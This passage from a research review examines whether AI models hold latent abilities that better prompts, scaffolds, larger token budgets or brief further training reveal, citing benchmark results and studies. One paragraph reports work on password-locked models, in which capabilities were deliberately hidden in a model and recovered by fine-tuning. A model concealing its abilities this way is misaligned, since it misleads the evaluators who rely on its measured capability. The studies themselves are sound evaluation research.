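Across the technologies and countries in Fink and colleagues' data, the median adoption lag is 36 years, and 80% of the estimates lie between 7 and 81 years. This range is too wide to be of much use, but it helps to ask whether a technology can run on equipment people already have. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?* reports that ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days, because the internet was already there. By contrast, clean energy technologies have typically taken decades to reach even 1% of their market.

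There seems to be no similar dataset for tooling gaps, so a forecaster has to rely on individual cases:

| Capability | Time until a usable tool |
|---|---|
| Web servers on multicore chips | Close to none |
| Electric motors in place of small steam engines | About 2 years |
| Neural networks on graphics chips | About 2 years |
| Scientific calculation on graphics chips | About 4 years |
| A separate motor for each factory machine | About 10 years, longer for some machines |
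| Ordinary programs on Itanium | Never |
| Ordinary programming of the Cell processor | Never |

Four of the seven had a tool within five years, and two never got one. The seventh, desktop programs on multicore chips, is harder to classify because tools existed but made the work difficult. A forecaster might start with about even odds that a new computing capability will have a usable tool within five years, and perhaps a one-in-four chance that it will have none after fifteen. With so few cases, none of them chosen at random, either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

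These odds should depend on what specialists can already do. Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips before CUDA, so the missing tool only had to make an existing capability easier to use. Itanium's supporters, by contrast, were counting on compilers that nobody had yet shown to be possible. Success by experts is encouraging but doesn't guarantee adoption, since experts also got excellent results from Cell.

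## Tests of language models with the same weights and better tools

Researchers can run an old language model years later with the same weights and a better prompt or scaffold to see what else it could have done from the start, much as modern chess software shows what a 1994 computer could have done. Keeping the weights fixed also makes the effect of the tools easier to isolate than it was with CUDA, which arrived together with a new chip.

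Such tests can still mislead, because a scaffold may use a hundred times as much computation, and companies sometimes change a model's weights without changing its name.

### Step-by-step prompting in 2022

Before 2022, researchers usually showed a language model a few solved problems that gave only the final answers, so the model also gave only a final answer to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to eight such examples, and the model then wrote out its own working. For example, if Adam buys 13 tickets at $9 each and has 4 left after a ride, the model would write that the ride took 13 − 4 = 9 tickets and so cost 9 × $9 = $81. Each step became part of the text from which the model predicted the next.

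On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, this raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. When Wei and colleagues replaced the working with a row of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no intermediate results, it scored about the same as with no working. Working that came after the answer didn't help either, so the model seems to have needed the intermediate results before it answered. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical working and gained nothing.

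Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same effect without any examples. They added the phrase "Let's think step by step" before the answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, this raised the score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems like the one about Adam, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Other phrases that encouraged reasoning also raised the score. "First," gave 77.3% and "Let's think" gave 57.5%, while the unrelated word "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. Scores on common-sense questions did not improve.

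Both groups described text-davinci-002 as a version of GPT-3, but it did not have the weights of the GPT-3 that OpenAI presented in May 2020. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), OpenAI made it by training GPT-3 further on computer code and then fine-tuning it on examples. Its scores therefore can't show what GPT-3 could do in 2020. Fortunately, Kojima and colleagues also tested the original model. These are the results on MultiArith, in per cent:

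| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples, answers only | Eight examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 (2020) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

The effect holds on the original weights but is much weaker. Given the right examples, GPT-3 could solve about 44% of these problems from the day OpenAI finished training it. The rise to 93% also needed the later training. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) goes further and reports that text-davinci-001 "could not do CoT well" (CoT means chain of thought, or step-by-step working). That seems too strong, because the phrase alone raised that model's score by 40 points.

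In 2021, nine months after GPT-3, Reynolds and McDonell published a similar prompt, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but they didn't measure how well it worked across different tasks. The worked examples came 20 months after GPT-3, and the five-word phrase came after 24 months. The delay was shorter for the stronger ability of text-davinci-002. The model's training data ran to June 2021, so that ability had existed for at most about seven months when Wei and colleagues published their method.

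Anyone who could use the model could type the phrase, so the tooling gap, as measured by the four dates, was close to zero. The whole wait came before the demonstration, in the period that historical records usually can't measure.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 15 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 15 on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into training computation. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a method is

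$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

where $C$ is the computation used to train the model, and $C'$ is the computation that would have produced a model equally good without the method. Suppose that ten times the training computation adds 15 points to a test score, and a new prompt also adds 15 points. The prompt then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If every further tenfold increase adds another 15 points, a method that adds $g$ points is worth a factor of $10^{g/15}$. A gain of 30 points would be worth a factor of 100, and a gain of 5 points about 2.

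They reviewed published results for five types of enhancement. Most were worth more than 5 times the training computation and some more than 20. These are examples of each type:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 | 0.1% | Same |
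| Prompting | Worked examples with reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores many possible solutions and learns from failed attempts | Over 10 | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Same |

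Only the prompting and scaffolding examples leave the weights unchanged. The last example has the same weakness as Alpaca, since the small model may be learning new skills from the large one. Paying 200 times as much per use is also trivial compared with training a new model when there is one important question to answer, but it would be a serious expense for a service with millions of users.

Davidson and colleagues compared results from studies with other purposes and ran no experiments of their own. For two of the estimates, they had to compare models from different families. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. For many agents, no sensible estimate is possible, because a bare model can't browse the web however long its developers train it.

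The measure also breaks down when extra training adds little to the score on the test in question. The version of PaLM with 540 billion weights took about 8.7 times as much computation to train as the one with 62 billion. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, they scored 12.5% and 7.0% on GSM8K without the step-by-step phrase, so 8.7 times the computation was worth 5.5 points. At that rate, the 3.5 points the phrase added to the smaller model's score are equivalent to about 4 times the computation, and the 30.5 points it added to the larger model's score are equivalent to about 160,000 times. The second figure is so high mainly because the larger model's extra training improved its score so little without the phrase.

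A typical gain of 5 to 20 times is therefore believable as a rough average for the methods of 2020 to 2023, but the individual figures are not very reliable. Multiplying them also wouldn't give the combined gain from several methods, because two methods may fix the same mistakes. The gains from step-by-step prompting were smaller when Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate with newer models.

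### Different scaffolds around one model

Researchers have since done the controlled experiments that this kind of estimate lacked. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model ran in three scaffolds:

- *ReAct*, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again;
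- a planner that writes a plan, followed by a fresh run of the same model that carries it out;
- a team of three roles, played by the same model, in which one plans, one acts and one reviews the work.

Starace registered the predictions in advance and gave each model three attempts at every question. These are the differences between the best and worst scaffold on the 86 harder questions, in percentage points:

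| Model | Counting crashed runs as failures | Leaving out runs affected by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The largest difference is for Opus, which scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the team of three roles. But ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two scaffolds had, and it lacked a text editor. The two scaffolds with planners had identical tools and helped Opus about equally, so the search tool may account for much of the 28 points. The comparison for Gemini is cleaner because the tools were the same. It scored 86% when one run planned and another carried out the plan, and 75% with the three roles.

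Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes the model plan may have partly replaced that reasoning. If so, it would add less to the same model with reasoning on.

A scaffold that doesn't suit the task can greatly lower a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports results from a short version of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of them in SWE-agent, a scaffold made for this work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fixed 46% and 12%. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models also changed with the scaffold.

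Two scaffolds that both suit a task can differ very little in performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding tools get more out of a model than the simpler scaffolds that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, normally uses. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in METR's own Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. Neither commercial tool was detectably better. When METR resampled its results to check how firm they were, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

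People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it proceeds, but METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. The result is therefore little evidence of how much these tools help a programmer, but it counts against the idea that METR's figures are far too low because its scaffolds are crude.

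Two scaffolds with the same average may also succeed at different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had to reproduce published research results using the original code. It solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12. Each scaffold must therefore have solved 6 tasks that the other missed, and together they solved 38. *ReCreate* (2026) found the same pattern with five scaffolds around one model. The best solved 147 software problems, and the five solved 184 between them.

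The 37 extra problems look like latent capability that a better scaffold could reach, but some are probably luck, because a model run twice in the same scaffold also solves a slightly different set of problems each time. To tell latent capability from luck, researchers would have to compare five scaffolds with five runs of the best one. In practice, someone would also need a way to recognise which answer was right.

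Good working habits may be part of what makes a scaffold good. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes three open-weight models that each attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. For all three models, runs in which the model tested its code after the last change had about twice the odds of success. Some of this difference arises because runs that are going well are more likely to reach a final test, but a scaffold can easily require one.

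### Larger budgets at the time of use

Models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, raised these limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, in one simple scaffold. The scaffold summarised earlier work when it became too long for the model to read, and let the model submit an answer and then try again.

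| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
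| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the limit didn't even double. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, from a lower starting point, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, even 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied a great deal from model to model.

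These gains are also somewhat higher than a user could expect. In half of the runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of the model's answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests.

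A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. On AISI's security tasks, raising one recent model's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the work it could reliably do from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, measured by how long the work takes a person.

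A larger budget differs from a better tool because the obstacle it removes is cost. That cost is steep, since in earlier AISI security tests each doubling of the budget raised success by only about as much as the previous doubling. However, the summaries that let a model continue past its normal reading limit are tooling, and without them much of the larger budget would have been useless.

### Automated searches for better scaffolds

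Until recently, a person who wanted a better scaffold had to think of it, write it and test it. Now a model can do much of this. It writes a scaffold, runs it on practice tasks, reads the scores and the records of failed attempts, and writes a new version. *CoTrace* (2026) describes how automated searches of this kind grew from single prompts in 2022 to whole agents by 2024. *HarnessFlow* (2026) lists more recent systems, including one that edits its own code.

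*Meta-Harness* (2026) reports that this kind of search beat hand-built scaffolds for TerminalBench-2. A search took a few hours, and Claude Code wrote the candidate scaffolds. If a search can do in hours what used to take engineers weeks, people will find many latent abilities much sooner, at least for tasks that a computer can score.

A search that tries many scaffolds on the same tasks will find some that happen to suit those tasks, which can make these gains look larger than they are. *MLExpert* (2026) guards against this by testing on problems that were not used in the search. It used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, and started from a scaffold that asked the model each question once. It searched for better scaffolds using 30 problems from the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, then tested the result without further changes on the 2023, 2024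 and 2026 problems. The improvements carried over to those years, but the best scaffold made 8.4 calls to the model per problem where the original made one, so some of the gain comes from the extra calls.

*MemoHarness* (2026) searched for scaffolds for GPT-5.3-Codex, with OpenAI's Codex scaffold as the baseline. The search helped most on long tasks with many actions. It added less on short programming problems, most of which the model could already solve. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites another study in which several search methods produced little improvement on tasks not used in the search. Automated search works in some cases, but there is little evidence so far that it produces large gains on all kinds of tasks.

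### Whether better models gain less

If a stronger model needs less help, the gains from scaffolds should shrink over time. Scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to show this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published results for several models in different scaffolds:

| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Difference (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
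| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 16% |

The difference in points falls sharply, but a model that already solves 73% has less room to improve. The best scaffold removed 16% of the failures for Opus, not much less than the 20% for GPT-4o (last column). The rows aren't strictly comparable, because different teams ran the tests and the last row combines two models. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so some of that model's 20-point difference may come from different weights.

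Starace had predicted that the best models would depend least on the scaffold. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the difference was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus after excluding the faulty runs. On the harder questions, however, Opus had the largest difference of all. This fits the idea that a scaffold matters most for tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that the gains shift to harder tasks as models improve.

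Developers can also train a model to do what a scaffold used to do for it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so there is little point in asking them to think step by step. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this kind of training on a small scale, with bracket-matching problems and a puzzle game. It put a small model in a scaffold, then trained other models to give the same answers without one. Large enough models matched the scaffolded model and eventually did better. Training can also make a model less dependent on a particular scaffold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its model on many kinds of tools and formats, and reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it performed robustly in eight different configurations.

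The trend is the opposite for larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally made better use of extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones were still improving at much larger budgets. A tester who keeps the same token limit every year will therefore miss more and more of what the newest models can do.

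### How long the methods took to arrive

For a few methods, we know both when the model was released and when the method was published. The list includes two methods that haven't come up yet. In *majority voting*, a model answers the same question many times and submits the most common answer. In *Tree of Thoughts*, the model proposes several next steps, rates them and explores the most promising.

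| Method | Model and release | Method published | Months after release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to split a problem into steps | Original GPT-3, May 2020 | February 2021 | 9 | Not measured across tasks at the time |
| Worked examples with reasoning | Original GPT-3, May 2020 | January 2022 | 20 | 8.1% to 44.3% on MultiArith |
| "Let's think step by step" | Original GPT-3, May 2020 | May 2022 | 24 | 3.3% to 19.0% on MultiArith |
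| Majority voting over 40 answers | PaLM, April 2022 | March 2022 | None | 43.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K |
| Tree of Thoughts | GPT-4, March 2023 | May 2023 | 2 | Large gains on puzzles and a writing task |
| LATS | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | October 2023 | Up to 11 | Beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a programming test |
| Search by *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 | Largest gains on long tasks |
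| Search by *MLExpert* | GPT-4.1 nano, April 2025 | October 2026 | 18 | Gains carried over to new problems |

The 18 months in the last row probably overstate how long anyone had to wait. The search could combine prompts, checks and votes, all known years before GPT-4.1 nano existed, and researchers often pick an old, small model because it is cheap to run. The same is true of most of the 2026 scaffold comparisons. ReAct dates from 2022, and METR first developed Triframe for a model from 2024, so both were ready when Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 came out. People have mostly had to adapt existing ideas to recent models, whereas for GPT-3 someone had to come up with a new one.

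The table can include only methods that somebody has already found, so it doesn't show that the waiting is nearly over. A similar table made in January 2021, eight months after GPT-3 appeared, would have had no row for step-by-step prompting, although the model could already have benefited from it.

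## Tests of whether further training reveals an ability or creates it

Developers usually train a base model further before they release it, and sometimes very little training improves a model greatly. In one 2025 experiment, 26 minutes of training nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics exam. The capability was latent only if the training revealed an ability the model already had rather than creating a new one. In that case, anyone with the weights could have drawn it out from the day of release.

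Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the two outcomes elicitation and creation. They are hard to distinguish because a language model gives every text some probability above zero, so in principle it could write any correct proof by chance. Li and Liu therefore treat an ability as present only if the model shows it within a realistic number of attempts. Elicitation makes behaviour already within that limit more reliable, while creation brings new behaviour within it. The classification can change with the limit. A solution that appears once in 5,000 attempts will probably look absent to a tester who makes 100 attempts and present to one who makes 50,000.

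### Signs that an ability was already there

To tell whether training revealed an ability or created it, we need to know how much information the examples added. Needing only a few examples suggests that the ability was already there, because a handful can't contain a whole subject, but a model can also learn a new telephone number from one example. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures this information by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. In some cases a few kilobytes were enough to adapt a pre-trained model to mathematics or translation. Strong performance often took megabytes or more, though, and post-training cut this to less than a kilobyte. By this measure, abilities are more or less accessible, with no sharp line between present and absent.

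Another sign that training reveals an existing ability is that it takes little computation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that is hard to classify this way. A copy of the open-weight model OLMo-2 saved at the end of pre-training got 2.5% of simple arithmetic problems right. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised its score by 79.5 points on average after 500 steps, while the same number of steps with random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points. The training was short, but most of the gain depended on rewarding right answers.

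The most widely used sign that further training reveals an ability, rather than creating it, is that the model sometimes succeeds without that training. But a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

### Success over many attempts

Researchers measure occasional success with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

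$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt fails 100 times in a row with probability $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, so it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

In practice, testers make $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts contains a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

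For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

Two models with the same average score can have very different pass@k. Suppose both score 2% on a test. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt will solve about 87% of them within 100 attempts, while one that always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the rest will still be at 2%.

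This also means that training can raise the score on a single attempt but lower the score on many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it might solve six of them 90% of the time and never solve the other four. Its average score on a single attempt would rise from 5% to 54%, but the share of problems it could be expected to solve at least once in 100 attempts would fall from 99% to 60%.

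### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Most of their models came from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

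These are the results for a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes existing reasoning more reliable without adding anything fundamentally new. A model trained by *distillation*, which uses solutions written by a stronger model, did better than the base model at every number of attempts, so they think distillation can add new ways of reasoning.

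The AIME result is weak evidence by itself, because 1,024 random guesses per problem would be expected to solve about 19 of the 30 problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's working for the hardest problems. The base model had occasionally reached the right answer to 25 hard school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was soundly reasoned. The programming results showed the same pattern and are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

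*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the weights change almost in a straight line during this kind of training, and cites this as evidence of elicitation. That evidence seems weak, since the weights could also change in a straight line while the model learns an ability it did not have before.

### Training on problems at the edge of reach

The training method helps explain why the range of solved problems narrows. The model typically makes eight attempts at a problem, and training makes attempts like those that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, common solutions to easier problems become more common, which makes rare ones even less likely.

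In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, while the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. They argue that a falling pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. Some of the apparent gains will be luck, because a model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

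A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. Their modified method made the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more room for other approaches. A version that concentrated on problems with few or no successes raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. On three other tests, pass@256 changed by less than half a point. The main benefit was preventing the usual losses, and the evidence that the model became able to solve new problems is weak.

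Under the standard method, longer training lowered the average score on two tests when the model had 256 attempts at each problem, from 75.2% after the 5th pass through the training problems to 70.6% after the 20th. The score with one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, so stopping early kept most of the benefit.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got larger gains by adding a teacher's worked solutions to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. However, training on the worked solutions is a small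 amount of distillation, so this doesn't show that rewards alone can take a model beyond its old limits.

### Old skills in new combinations

A model may have every skill a problem needs and still be unable to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their scores stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. Training on combinations works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 8 billion weights scored 74%, compared with 46% after training on single problems.

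The model may need to have seen some combinations of skills before reinforcement learning starts. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five parts if it had already studied worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it didn't improve, even though it had each of the skills separately. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains of up to 42% in pass@128, but only on tasks slightly harder than those in pre-training.

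*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation between elicitation and creation. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will succeed 12% of the time. This counts as creation under Li and Liu's definition, but someone who looked only at the steps would call it elicitation, because none of them is new. The label matters less than the effort the missing training takes for judging how long an ability might stay unused.

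### Large gains from about a thousand examples

Two experiments in early 2025 suggested that a model could need very little further training to show an ability. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already had some post-training, on long worked solutions to difficult problems.

| | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 817 |
| AIME 2024, before | 26.7% | 16.5% |
| AIME 2024, after | 50.0% | 57.1% |
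| MATH-500 (competition problems), before | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| MATH-500, after | 92.6% | 94.8% |

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, software added the word "Wait", which made it continue and often find its own mistake. This raised its AIME score by two problems out of 30, to 56.7%.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" suggests that the model could already reason, because pre-training includes a great deal of reasoning, and that the paper's training examples only activated this ability. Only 53.6% of the worked solutions in those examples were correct by the paper's own grading. This supports the suggestion, since the model was probably learning a way of working more than facts about mathematics.

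Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, also trained an older model of the same size on their examples: Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, whose pre-training included less mathematics. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, so the examples alone can't explain the newer model's score.

Even so, these training sets are less modest than a count of a thousand examples suggests. Ye and colleagues selected their 817 problems from tens of millions, using strong models to remove the easy ones. The solutions in s1 came from Google's Gemini, and many of those in LIMO came from other strong models, so both experiments also involved distillation. A thousand long solutions can take up several megabytes, far more than the few kilobytes that are sometimes enough. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random from the s1 collection brought the model to only 36.7% on AIME.

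The starting scores are also uncertain. On the same exam, the same model scored 26.7% when Muennighoff and colleagues had it write its most likely answer once, and 16.5% when Ye and colleagues averaged 16 more varied attempts. The 10.2-point difference is 44% as large as the gain reported for s1 and a quarter as large as the gain reported for LIMO.

Greenblatt and Roger (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that training a model on a few good demonstrations is often enough to recover an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden in it. The method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than any person.

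### Memorised answers and random rewards

Qwen2.5 came out several months after the 2024 AIME, so its pre-training data may include the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) warns that this kind of contamination may make the family's results on common mathematics tests unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size.

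Memorised answers can't easily account for all of LIMO's gains. The starting model had seen the same material and still did badly. The score also rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on a 2024 Chinese competition, which Ye and colleagues chose because it was recent. But if a model does recall a stored answer, the training has revealed memory rather than reasoning.

In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, even random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. The gains were small or negative for Llama and OLMo-2, and they largely disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to shortcuts to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the cause, because the problems it used for training don't appear among the listed sources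 for Qwen2.5-Math.

Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic questions, so memorised test questions can't explain their results. Random rewards barely improved copies of OLMo-2 saved during pre-training. But they raised the score of a copy saved shortly after the start of *mid-training*, a later stage that uses more carefully selected text, by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. Most of that average gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59% or more. Since random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, Mao and colleagues propose them as a test of what a model can already almost do.

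Training with random rewards is still an erratic test. Across twelve copies from mid-training, its average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Choosing the best run also requires the right answers, which reintroduces the information that random rewards were meant to exclude. And the model may only have learned to produce its answers more consistently.

They gave two copies of OLMo-2 the same training with ordinary rewards. Both had scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems beforehand, but after training the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. Testers therefore learn little from a low score about how much a model could gain from a small amount of further training.

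### How much remains to be drawn out

Some researchers think today's leading models have little untapped ability that is easy to reach. Developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever already works. It should have drawn out most of the easily reached ability on the tasks it covers, given a similar budget for each answer. For messier work that no program can check, these researchers use a model's performance on heavily trained tasks as a bound, as mentioned earlier. They also note that many failures look like shallow reasoning, which a better prompt or scaffold wouldn't fix, and that few hidden superhuman skills have turned up.

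Others expect more surprises because there have already been several. Step-by-step prompting came 20 months after GPT-3, and the reasoning models that followed showed that earlier post-training had left a lot of ability unused. Developers tend to move on to the next model before they have studied the last one thoroughly. They have also put far more effort into programming than into tasks such as running a small business, where agents still make mistakes they seldom make in code. The gap between what models can do and what developers get them to do could grow if current methods of elicitation work less well on more capable models. Greenblatt and Roger's warning about tasks with no good human demonstrators is some reason to worry about this.

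Yue and colleagues found that their trained models solved 24 to 28% of the test problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 69% at least once in 256 attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning had captured only part of the base model's ability, but the extra successes are useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among 256. The models were also small and their training brief by the standards of leading developers, so the figure can't be carried over to the newest systems.

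The bound from trained tasks is probably too high in most cases, because the experiments with combined skills show that a model can be excellent at each part of a job and still fail at the whole, and that fixing this may take new training. The bound would be too low if a model were better at a task nobody had trained or tested it on than at the tasks its developers had worked on. No one can rule that out, but there is little evidence for it so far.

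The more convincing view is that most of the easy gains in mathematics and programming are gone. There are hardly any measurements for messy work, because pass@k requires a way to check thousands of answers. Researchers could build such a check for one neglected task, then give a leading model the same small amount of training on that task and on a programming task of similar difficulty. If the score on the neglected task rose much faster, the model probably had a good deal of unused ability at it.

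## Observation of AI at work: what models can do and what they are used for

AI models do well in tests of ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Yet only a quarter of American businesses use AI, and most of those use it in just a few parts of the business.

Surveys can measure the difference between what models can do and what people use them for, but they cannot establish whether it exists because firms are slow to reorganise or because models do worse at real jobs than on tests.

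### Who uses AI, and how often

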